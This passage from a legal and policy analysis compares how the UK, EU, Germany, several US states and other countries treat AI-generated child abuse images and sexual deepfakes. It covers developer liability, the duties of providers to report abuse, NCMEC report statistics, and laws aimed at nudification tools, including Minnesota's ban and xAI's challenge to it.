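For images of adults, Parliament dealt with sharing first. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an image that shows, or appears to show, someone in an intimate state without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the sharer meant to cause distress, although that intent makes the offence more serious. Threatening to share such an image is also a crime.

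The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares the image. A person in England who nudifies a photograph commits the crime as soon as the image is generated, so an input filter that refuses the request prevents the offence. In a country that punishes only sharing, the same filter stops people from making an image they could later share illegally. Keeping the image is not a separate offence in England and Wales, and another law covers tools built to make such images.

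### The European Union and Germany

EU directives set goals that member states' laws must meet, and states can usually go further. Directive 2011/93, on child sexual abuse, requires states to criminalise CSAM, including "realistic images" of a child who does not exist. But a state may exempt someone who makes such an image and keeps it solely for private use, as long as no real abuse material was used to make it and there is no risk of it spreading. This resembles the result in *Anderegg*, except that each legislature can decide whether to allow the exemption. The condition on source material could be hard to apply to an AI image, because the user rarely knows what the model was trained on.

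The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024, partly to make clear that the definition covers AI-generated material. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2025 and then began negotiating the final text with national governments.

EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, covers deepfakes of adults. By June 2027, states must make it a crime to produce or alter an image so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then make it accessible to the public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't require states to criminalize making an image and keeping it, and may not require them to criminalize sending it to a single friend. It may not cover a fake picture that only shows someone naked either, because the rule on manipulated images refers to sexual activities.

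German law distinguishes realistic sexual images of children from artistic ones. According to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), the realistic category includes photorealistic and other lifelike images, while drawings and animations count as artistic and are only partly criminal. For example, publishing a pornographic drawing of a child is a crime, but possessing one is not.

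Germany's possession offence also depends on the age of the person depicted. It covers real and realistic images of children under 14, but for those aged 14 to 17 it covers only images of something that actually happened. Keeping a realistic synthetic image of an invented 16-year-old is therefore not a possession offence, although publishing it is a crime. A filter that followed German law exactly would have to judge whether a picture is realistic and whether an invented person looks 13 or 15, and no filter could do this reliably.

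### South Korea, Australia, Japan and Canada

Since 2024, anyone in South Korea who knowingly possesses, buys, stores or watches a sexual deepfake made without consent can face up to three years in prison. The maker can face up to seven years, and prosecutors no longer have to show that the maker planned to distribute the image.

Under Australia's federal law, also from 2024, sharing sexual material of an adult without consent carries up to six years in prison, or up to seven if the person who shared it also created or altered it. Making a sexual deepfake of an adult is not a federal crime by itself, though some Australian states have made it one.

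Japan's child pornography law protects real children, so it generally doesn't apply to manga, anime or wholly invented characters. It can still apply to an image that depicts an actual child. In 2020, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from photographs of a real girl. Prosecutors can also use the general obscenity law against people who distribute explicit images, regardless of who the images show.

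Canada's law covers any visual representation of someone who is, or is depicted as, under 18. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps entirely for personal use. The judges had diaries and drawings in mind. It is unclear whether someone who generates an image with a company's model has created it "alone", and an image made on a remote service may not be entirely private.

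### One model offered worldwide

A company that offers one closed model in all these countries can estimate each user's country from their internet address or payment details, then block a request only where the result would be illegal. In January 2026, X's safety team announced that Grok would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal. But users can disguise their location, and the provider has to keep track of dozens of changing laws. A user may also make an image where it is lawful and send it to a country where it is not.

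Developers could instead follow the strictest rules everywhere, but no country is strictest on every point, so they would have to combine parts of different laws. South Korea goes furthest on possessing deepfakes of adults, while England punishes private possession of CSAM that may be lawful in parts of the United States. A model that met all these rules would refuse sexual images of anyone who looks under 18, in any style, and of any identifiable adult. It would also refuse adults who want such images of themselves, because it usually cannot check consent.

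In theory, applying the strictest country's rule everywhere is attractive when a company loses little by doing so. Few companies want to sell sexual images of children even where they would be legal, so a separate version for Japan would bring in little money and a lot of bad publicity. OpenAI's published rules for its models ban sexual content involving minors everywhere, but ethics or concern for reputation could explain this as well as foreign law does. Companies have more reason to vary their rules by country for sexual images of invented adults, because many paying customers want them and they are legal in most of these countries.

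An open-weight developer can't vary its safeguards by country. Its licence can forbid illegal uses or exclude certain countries, but the developer can't see who complies. Filtering the training data affects every user, so a developer that wants its safeguards to meet the strictest country's law has to give every other country the same restricted model.

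## Developers' intent and knowledge of misuse

When someone uses an AI model to make an illegal image, the user is the main offender. A prosecutor who also wants to charge the developer usually has to show that the developer helped with the crime as an accomplice, which is called aiding and abetting.

### When the developer is an accomplice

It is usually easy to show that the developer helped, because the user couldn't have generated the image without a model. The developer's state of mind is harder to prove. Someone who lends a friend a ladder for a burglary is an accomplice, but a shop that sells ladders isn't, even though its owner surely knows that some burglars use them. The developer of a general image model is usually more like the shop. Countries differ on how much a developer may suspect about misuse before supplying the model becomes a crime.

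American courts give companies considerable leeway when customers misuse their products. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about an Islamic State attack, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided the attack merely by knowing that the group used their services and doing too little to remove it. A developer who knows only that some unidentified users make CSAM could rely on similar reasoning.

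German law has a lower threshold for intent. It can treat a person as acting intentionally if they recognise that a crime may follow from their actions and accept that risk, which lawyers call conditional intent. A developer could therefore face criminal liability for releasing a model with weak safeguards, if doing so amounts to accepting the risk that users will make CSAM.

### The German study

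Mojica-Hanke and colleagues tried to work out when this would happen. Two computer scientists wrote a baseline scenario and a list of properties to vary, such as how the developer publishes the model. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office and two legal scholars then assessed the scenarios separately. They resolved some initial differences through discussion, so the findings are the four experts' agreed interpretation of the statutes. The researchers report no convictions, knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, and acknowledge that other German lawyers might disagree.

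In the baseline scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately makes realistic CSAM with it. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards in training but has no control over the model after release. The terms of use don't mention CSAM.

Under German law, a user who generates CSAM with a model commits the main offence. The developer may be an accomplice, but only if prosecutors can prove intent, because the offence doesn't cover negligence. German criminal law doesn't apply to companies, so if a company released the model, prosecutors would charge its legal representative rather than the engineers.

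The experts then changed the scenario one property at a time.

Whether a developer built a model for general use or for something harmless, like furniture catalogues, makes no difference to intent. But if the developer advertises that the model can generate nudity, prosecutors can use that to help prove intent, though it is weak evidence alone because adult nudity is legal. Intent is clear when the stated purpose is CSAM, as it is for some adapters on the dark web.

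If a third party modifies a model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user's crime. Prosecutors could still charge the original developer, or any other contributor, if their actions enabled the abuse.

**Terms of use.** Banning CSAM in the terms of use doesn't protect the developer. A prosecutor could cite the ban as evidence that the developer foresaw the abuse and accepted the risk. Omitting the ban would help little, because technically experienced people will struggle to convince a court that they believed nobody would misuse their model.

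Moderation, which includes cleaning the training data, post-training safeguards, adversarial testing and monitoring, helps developers much more. The experts think an aiding charge is unlikely if state-of-the-art moderation reduces the risk of CSAM to a level that criminal law tolerates. Weak or missing moderation, or a decision to skip a safeguard because it costs too much, may show that the developer consciously accepted the risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues don't say how much remaining risk the law tolerates.

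In practice, the German rule resembles a negligence standard. Prosecutors can use poor safeguards as evidence of intent, even though carelessness is not itself a crime.

Safeguards have to be state of the art when the user gets access to the model, which for a downloadable model means when it is downloaded, not when it is published. If a researcher publishes a well-filtered model in 2026 and someone downloads it in 2029, when much better safeguards exist, the researcher may be at risk for having left the old version online. This is a particular problem for academics, who often put models in permanent archives that don't allow changes. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that archives adopt removal policies for such cases.

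For a hosted model, the provider's intent and knowledge matter at the time of each request. The provider has to keep its safeguards current, but can do so by updating one system.

A developer whose model makes only drawings still faces legal risk, because publishing a drawn abuse image is a crime in Germany and the developer can't tell which users intend to publish.

Moving servers out of Germany doesn't protect developers from prosecution, because German law covers CSAM offences committed abroad by foreigners. It is unclear whether prosecutors would pursue such cases.

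### Storing, sharing and selling the images

A provider that keeps users' requests and images may end up storing CSAM. Under the EU's Digital Services Act and the German law that accompanies it, the provider isn't criminally liable for this as long as it doesn't know about the material and removes or blocks it without delay once it finds out. A provider that knows about the images and leaves them in place may be committing an offence.

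People responsible for a service may be helping to distribute CSAM if they know that users are sharing it through the service and allow this to continue. They could become the main offenders if they sell users' histories knowing that the data contain CSAM.

### The advice to host models

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to prefer models that run on the provider's own servers over downloadable ones. A host can update its filters, delete illegal images and, if nothing else works, shut the model down. An open-weight developer cannot do any of this to copies users have already downloaded.

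Liability rules that depend on knowledge can favour open release, because a developer that hosts its model learns more about abuse than one that releases the weights. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that an open-weight developer may have the relevant knowledge anyway, because experts know how people misuse image models. This argument is fairly strong under German law, where accepting a general risk can be enough, but weaker where prosecutors have to show that the developer knew about a particular crime.

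It is also unclear whether German prosecutors would bring such a case. The closest precedent Mojica-Hanke and colleagues give is from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had accessed CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but German providers didn't get legal certainty until a new law in 2007. Prosecutors have therefore charged the head of an ordinary technology company before, but the case doesn't show that a conviction would survive an appeal.

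### How a closed service learns about abuse

A closed provider can use filters to check prompts, uploaded pictures and outputs for abuse. It also keeps a log so that a human reviewer can look into suspicious cases. The provider can then ban the account and report the user.

Hash matching only catches copies of images that someone has already identified, so it can't recognise newly generated ones. To detect those, providers use classifiers, programs that estimate whether an image shows abuse. Classifiers are difficult to build because AI developers can use hashes of CSAM but generally can't possess the images or train on them (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

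OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes most of these steps. The company checks uploads against hashes of known CSAM and runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. It says it reports all instances of CSAM, including requests for it, and immediately bans the accounts. Investigators watch for banned users who open new accounts. If the abuse happens in an app that another company has built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI tells that company to ban the user, and bans the company itself if the problem persists.

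Other developers have similar systems. Runway, which makes video models, uses hashes and a classifier to scan everything users provide, and permanently bans people who break its CSAM rules, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Amazon blocks exploitative prompts and responses. It also puts an invisible watermark on every picture its own image models generate, which may help investigators trace an image to the model.

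At OpenAI, human experts review a case only if a classifier has flagged it. The classifier's threshold therefore largely determines what the company's staff know about misuse. Raising the threshold means they look through fewer innocent pictures but miss more abuse.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which it offers free to vetted organisations. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag about 520 and still find roughly 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to about 19%.

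Three companies that were early users of the classifier measured different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children. These figures can't be compared, because the first two measure how often a flag was confirmed or led to a ban, while the third measures how much abuse the classifier found. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes the classifier's training, testing and known limitations.

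OpenAI changed its account controls at the same time. ChatGPT now interrupts people who try to find abusive material, warns them of the consequences and points them to help. It also deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeat offenders may face longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. This approach is milder than the immediate ban OpenAI described in 2025, though the two may apply to different conduct. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that app developers use warnings and hash matching too.

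Open-weight developers have only indirect evidence of how people use their models. Mai and colleagues list examples such as download counts, sample images uploaded to model-sharing sites, and watermarks on pictures that later turn up elsewhere. Developers can also ask for contact details before a download, but then they know only who has the model, not how that person uses it.

### The American duty to report

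In the United States, section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires companies that find CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). They must report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of an apparent offence, according to the current text in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children.

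The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) makes reporting optional if the provider knows only that someone may be planning an offence. A refused prompt might sometimes fall into this category, so OpenAI's practice of reporting requests may go further than the law requires.

The law applies to "providers". Congress adopted that shorter term in the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*, but it still means services that let people communicate electronically and services that offer the public computer storage or processing. A company that runs an image model for its customers probably falls into the second group. Kale and colleagues say that both AI developers and the platforms that host AI tools must report and retain CSAM. But someone who publishes a model file without running a service is probably not a provider, and would rarely see anything to report.

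Section 2258A expressly doesn't require providers to monitor users or search for CSAM. The reason is constitutional. If the government made companies search, courts might treat them as its agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. A company that searches has to pay for reviewers and file reports, and it risks a fine if it knowingly fails to report what it finds. Because searching is optional, a company can avoid most of these burdens by never doing it.

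It is unclear how often this deters companies from searching. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies had registered to file reports, but only just over 300 filed any in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. Only 78 companies used NCMEC's list of hashes. These figures are consistent with many companies preferring not to search, but some may have had nothing to find. The big closed developers search even though the reporting duty doesn't require it, so bad publicity, ethics or other laws must outweigh their incentive not to.

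Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering CSAM, so a company can't comply just by waiting until it learns of a particular image. On its page about the Act, OpenAI says it is committed to complying and lists its measures to prevent, detect and respond to illegal content. The page connects these safeguards to the law but doesn't show that OpenAI introduced any of them because of it.

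Legal protection for companies that look for AI-generated CSAM could also help. OpenAI has supported a New York bill that would protect responsible efforts to detect and report it, partly because American law restricts how developers can test their models for it.

### What NCMEC's figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that these reports are tips and don't correspond to separate victims or images. Many don't involve generated images.

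| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Some connection to AI, but too little information to tell what | More than 200,000 |
| Using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
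| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |

Only about 7,000 reports clearly concern someone who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, though the larger categories probably include more such cases.

NCMEC's total for 2025 fell from the 1.5 million given in its annual report to about 400,000 after Amazon retracted its reports of files that turned out not to be CSAM. Amazon's AI division had accounted for more than 1.1 million of the original total. Its reports were about pictures and videos that Amazon had collected from the public web to train its models and had removed before training. When Amazon later had people check the 1,098,047 files, they found that 99.6% were false positives and 4,376 were CSAM.

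In January 2026, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn complained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the press and a Senate press release had wrongly presented the figures for early 2025 as evidence of a flood of AI-generated CSAM. At least 78% of the reports behind those figures came from Amazon and involved no AI-generated CSAM. Kale and colleagues' 2026 paper still describes more than 440,000 reports from the same period as reports of "AI-generated material".

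Pfefferkorn blames both NCMEC and Amazon. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick whether they are reporting a new synthetic image, a text prompt or an old photograph in a training set. Amazon gave almost no detail and deliberately set its scanner to flag too much. NCMEC told her that it was redesigning its systems, but that companies would still decide how much detail to provide.

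Amazon's false alarms also show how the reporting duty can affect a company that does search. The law fines companies for failing to report, so a company that isn't sure about a file has a reason to report it anyway. Doing so protects the company but takes up NCMEC's time.

NCMEC's own labels better indicate how much AI-generated material companies and the public report. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled only about 11,000 that way. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims.

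### What developers publish

OpenAI sent 947 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. It sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, the latest figure in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

These numbers don't show how often OpenAI's models generate CSAM. Many reports are about pictures that users uploaded or requests that the model refused. OpenAI may also file several reports about one user or one image. More customers, new features and better detection could have contributed to the increase.

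Comparing developers is even harder. Google publishes its total number of reports but doesn't say how many involve AI. Amazon says it isn't aware of its models generating CSAM, but that statement is only as reassuring as Amazon's ability to detect it. An open-weight developer may report nothing. A company that reports a lot of abuse may be looking harder for it, so regulators who judged developers by these totals would punish companies for searching.

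The quality of reports also varies. NCMEC named twelve companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to tell where the offence took place. They included Amazon's AI division, the chatbot company Character Technologies, the image-generation company Invoke AI, and xAI. NCMEC said that Amazon and xAI had improved significantly by early 2026. OpenAI's child-safety proposals, published in April 2026, call for more detailed reports that include users' prompts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*.

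### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults. After critics attacked the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). According to TechSpot, he also said that the new mode wouldn't turn ChatGPT into a porn generator.

OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult-content option twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those three groups. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It also said it was concentrating on other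 products. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported there was still no launch date.

In theory, liability gives developers a reason to avoid adult content. The German experts thought that advertising nudity could help prosecutors prove intent, and a model that makes sexual images of adults needs better safeguards against making them of children. But OpenAI's plan was for written erotica, and the company didn't cite the law on synthetic images as a reason for dropping it.

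## Laws aimed at the image generator itself

A developer can be an accomplice only if a user commits a crime, and prosecutors must then link the developer's state of mind to what the user did. Several newer laws drop that requirement and regulate the generator directly. Under most of them, a company can break the law by making or supplying a tool, even if investigators never find an image made with it.

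Lawmakers have used three tests to tell an abuse tool from an ordinary photo editor. Under a purpose test, liability depends on what the tool was made for. Under a function test, it depends on what the tool does when people use it, and under a safeguards test, on how well the provider guards against abuse. Some laws combine two of these tests.

| Law | Test | Operative words | Maximum penalty | Status |
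|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on CSAM generators | Purpose | "made or adapted" | 5 years in prison | Not in force as of August 2026 |
| UK offence on nudification tools | Purpose, with a safeguards defence | "all reasonable steps" | 3 years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Tennessee HB 0769 | Purpose | "specifically designed" | Prison | In force |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Purpose | "sole intent" | Civil penalty | In force |
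| Minnesota HF 1606 | Function | "nudify an image or video" | $500,000 per use | On hold since 2 October 2026 |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Safeguards | "reasonable safeguards" | Civil action by the state | Enacted in 2025 |
| EU Regulation 2026/1744 | Purpose or safeguards | "reasonable and adequate" | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

### Tools made for child abuse images

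Section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 applies a purpose test. Once the section is in force, it will be a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" abuse images of children. This includes programs, electronic files and services, so the offence can apply to a complete model, an adapter or a website.

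The images covered include drawings and cartoons as well as pseudo-photographs. Parallel sections of the Act create the same offence in Northern Ireland and Scotland, though the Scottish version leaves out non-photographic images. An adapter made only for drawing abuse cartoons could therefore be illegal in London but fall outside this offence in Edinburgh.

Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they can prove they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. People who make or adapt one do not have this defence, presumably because they know what they are building it for.

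A company can commit the offence. If it does so with the "consent or connivance" of a director or manager, that person is also guilty and can go to prison. Connivance roughly means knowing about the wrongdoing and letting it continue.

The government promised in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no exemption for them. The developer of a general image model is protected because it did not make or adapt the model for abuse. This protection probably holds even if the model has no filters, so section 72 gives such a developer little reason to add any.

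The offence is better suited to people who adapt models for abuse. The factsheet describes an anonymous webpage with links to models that offenders had optimised to depict 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Offenders also sell such models to each other at significant profit. These files have no plausible innocent purpose, but owning one was legal in Britain before the Act.

Another new offence, in section 77, covers people who run, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation. It could apply to somebody who runs a generator as a website for abusers. The maximum sentence is ten years. As of August 2026, the government had not brought this section into force either.

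American purpose tests are similar. Tennessee's HB 0769, in effect since July 2025, makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software "specifically designed" to create AI-generated CSAM. A general model merely capable of making such images doesn't fit that description. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, has the narrowest wording. It forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes, so a company that can show any other genuine reason for building its tool has a good defense.

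### Britain's offence on nudification tools

Section 99 of the Act sets a different kind of purpose test for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in a letter that the original clause responded to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords.

The offence is to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Under the UK government's text, a thing meets that description if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use, "having regard to all the circumstances", so prosecutors don't have to prove what use the maker had in mind. Calling an undressing app a "wardrobe assistant" therefore gives its operator little protection if the sample pictures, the pricing and most of the customers indicate that it is for making intimate images.

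The accused then has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The word "all" makes this demanding, because the defence could fail if the company skipped a single cheap and obvious precaution.

The offence seems to cover tools for consenting adults as well, since consent is relevant only to this defence. If a company sold an app that let people make nude pictures of themselves, a reasonable person would probably call it a generator of intimate images. The company would then have to show that it tried to keep out other people's photographs, for example by comparing the face in the uploaded picture with a live picture of the user.

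Section 99 is aimed at suppliers because, unlike section 72, it does not punish possession. It can also apply to British companies that act abroad. It is much harder to enforce against an anonymous foreign operator with no staff or assets in Britain.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota's law applies regardless of purpose. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the country. But Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

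The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify an image or video" or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that did not appear in the original picture of an identifiable person. The definition applies only if the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person pictured. The law also prohibits advertising such a service.

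The person in the picture can sue if either they or the defendant lives in Minnesota. That person can seek up to three times their actual damages, including for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and legal costs. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

The ban doesn't apply if nudifying a picture with the tool requires the user's "technical skill", which the law defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". Painting a naked body onto a photograph by hand takes this kind of skill, unlike uploading a photograph and pressing a button. Spending an hour rewording a prompt is harder to classify.

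The exemption requires skill in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output", so the effort of installing an open-weight model at home probably doesn't count. A company could bring its editor within the exemption by making it harder to use. Removing an easy feature would then protect the company more than adding a filter to it.

Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) argues that the law is far too broad. It has no exception for consent, so a service could break it by letting a woman undress a picture of herself. State law defines intimate parts to include the inner thigh, the groin and "the breast of a human being", a definition that might cover a shirtless man or somebody in a bikini. A company's good-faith efforts to prevent abuse are no defence.

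Reason says the law could cover a *South Park* parody in which a fake Donald Trump wanders naked through a desert, but the law requires that viewers would believe the body was really his, and few would. The bikini example is more convincing, because an AI-generated picture of somebody's thighs can look entirely real, and many people would use such a feature only to shop for swimwear.

Despite these concerns, the state Senate passed the bill unanimously and all but one member of the House backed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which often opposes restrictions on speech, also backed the bill in *HF 1606* (2026).

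### xAI's challenge

On 27 July 2026, five days before Minnesota's ban took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the ban is an overbroad restriction on speech. American courts can strike down a law as overbroad if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the state may validly ban some of the speech it covers.

On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. He also found that xAI would not suffer irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as writing that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional argument.

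On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so neither court has explained whether the First Amendment allows a function test for image generators.

The hold may also be narrower than the headlines suggest. xAI had asked the trial court to stop enforcement only against xAI, and the attorney general is the only defendant. People shown in nudified pictures might therefore still be able to sue companies, or at least companies other than xAI.

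xAI told the appeals court that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. Under Minnesota's law, that would help xAI only to the extent that the protections work. Each nudified picture that gets past them could still lead to a penalty.

### The European Union's ban

Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 lets the attorney general sue the provider of an image generator that lacks "reasonable safeguards". The EU's safeguards test is newer and much more detailed.

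Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans uses of AI that the EU considers too harmful. In April 2026, while the EU was revising the Act, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued for adding sexual deepfakes to the banned uses, because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act deal mainly with how these images spread on platforms, not how people make them. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

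The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a prohibition on AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It also adds a prohibition on systems that generate CSAM, as EU law already defines it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to make existing systems comply.

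A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market or into service, can break the rules in two ways. The first is a purpose test, which the provider fails if the system is intended to make the prohibited images. The second applies to systems intended for something else, and three things must all be true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
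- Users can get this outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent the images and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The Regulation does not define "reproducible". Its ordinary meaning suggests that users can get the result again by doing much the same thing, so one freak output would not be enough. An outcome is reasonably foreseeable if a sensible provider would have expected it. Nudification has been in the news for several years, so the provider of a realistic image editor could hardly argue that it did not expect this use.

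The recitals, which explain a regulation's aims and help courts interpret it, list safeguards that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. These safeguards address different parts of the test. If data cleaning leaves a model unable to make a convincing nude, the outcome isn't reproducible and the provider needs no further defence. Otherwise, the provider depends on its filters and its response to complaints.

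According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the images. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results and not just a policy document. But the recitals are more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the images. Because only the article is binding, a provider whose filters let a small share of requests through cannot be certain that it complies.

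Providers also have to watch for known ways around their safeguards, including those that take little technical work. Once people report a bypass, the provider should fix it as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. Under the recitals, an open-source release may call for different measures than a web service.

The EU's ban avoids most of the criticisms of Minnesota's. Its list of intimate parts does not include the thigh or a man's chest, and the recitals allow partly nude pictures that reveal neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. They also exclude from the ban cartoonish images of adults, virtual fitting rooms and medical images to which the patient consents. Brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background doesn't count as manipulation, because it exposes nothing new.

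A company can still sell a system for making intimate images of real people, but only if it has a reliable way to collect their consent and show that they gave it. AlgorithmWatch had called for mandatory consent requests whenever a system depicts a real person. The final rule is narrower, so an ordinary photo editor doesn't have to ask everyone in a picture for permission before removing an object from it.

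Deployers, who use an AI system in their work, have a lighter duty and break the law only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited images. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected editor for ordinary pictures does not break this rule if a nude appears by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban doesn't apply to a man who nudifies a colleague's photograph for himself, although national criminal law may.

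The fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, according to algeriatech.news. The higher limit applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. National authorities enforce most of the rules, but the EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large platforms.

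The same article advises image companies to test their systems for this ability, add several layers of safeguards and restrict customers' access to fine-tuning. This advice is not evidence that companies have taken these steps. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 date from February 2025, before the EU added these prohibitions.

### One photo editor under three tests

Suppose a company runs an online photo editor that lets users mark part of a picture and type what they want to see there. Most users remove strangers from holiday photographs or change the colour of a sofa, and the company has never advertised nudity. But a user can also mark a woman's dress and ask for bare skin.

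The table shows how the laws would probably treat four versions of this editor.

| Version | UK offence on CSAM generators | UK offence on nudification tools | Minnesota | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI editor without filters | Legal | Probably legal | Violation for each nudified picture | Illegal |
| AI editor with good filters that a few users get past | Legal | Legal | Violation for each picture that gets through | Probably legal |
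| AI editor advertised for undressing other people | Legal unless made for images of children | Illegal | Violation for each picture and for the advertising | Illegal |
| Manual brushes only, with no AI | Legal | Legal | Exempt | Outside the AI Act |

Section 72 and the laws in Tennessee and Texas treat the first two versions the same. The company benefits from marketing carefully and from not training its model for the forbidden use, but not from adding a filter. A filter might even look like evidence that the company foresaw abuse, though foreseeing abuse is very different from designing a tool for it.

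The British offence on nudification tools gives the company a modest reason to add filters. A reasonable person would probably not see the unfiltered editor as a nudification tool, but that could change if people learned what it could do and most of its traffic came from users undressing people in photographs. Filters make this less likely and help the company prove that it took all reasonable steps.

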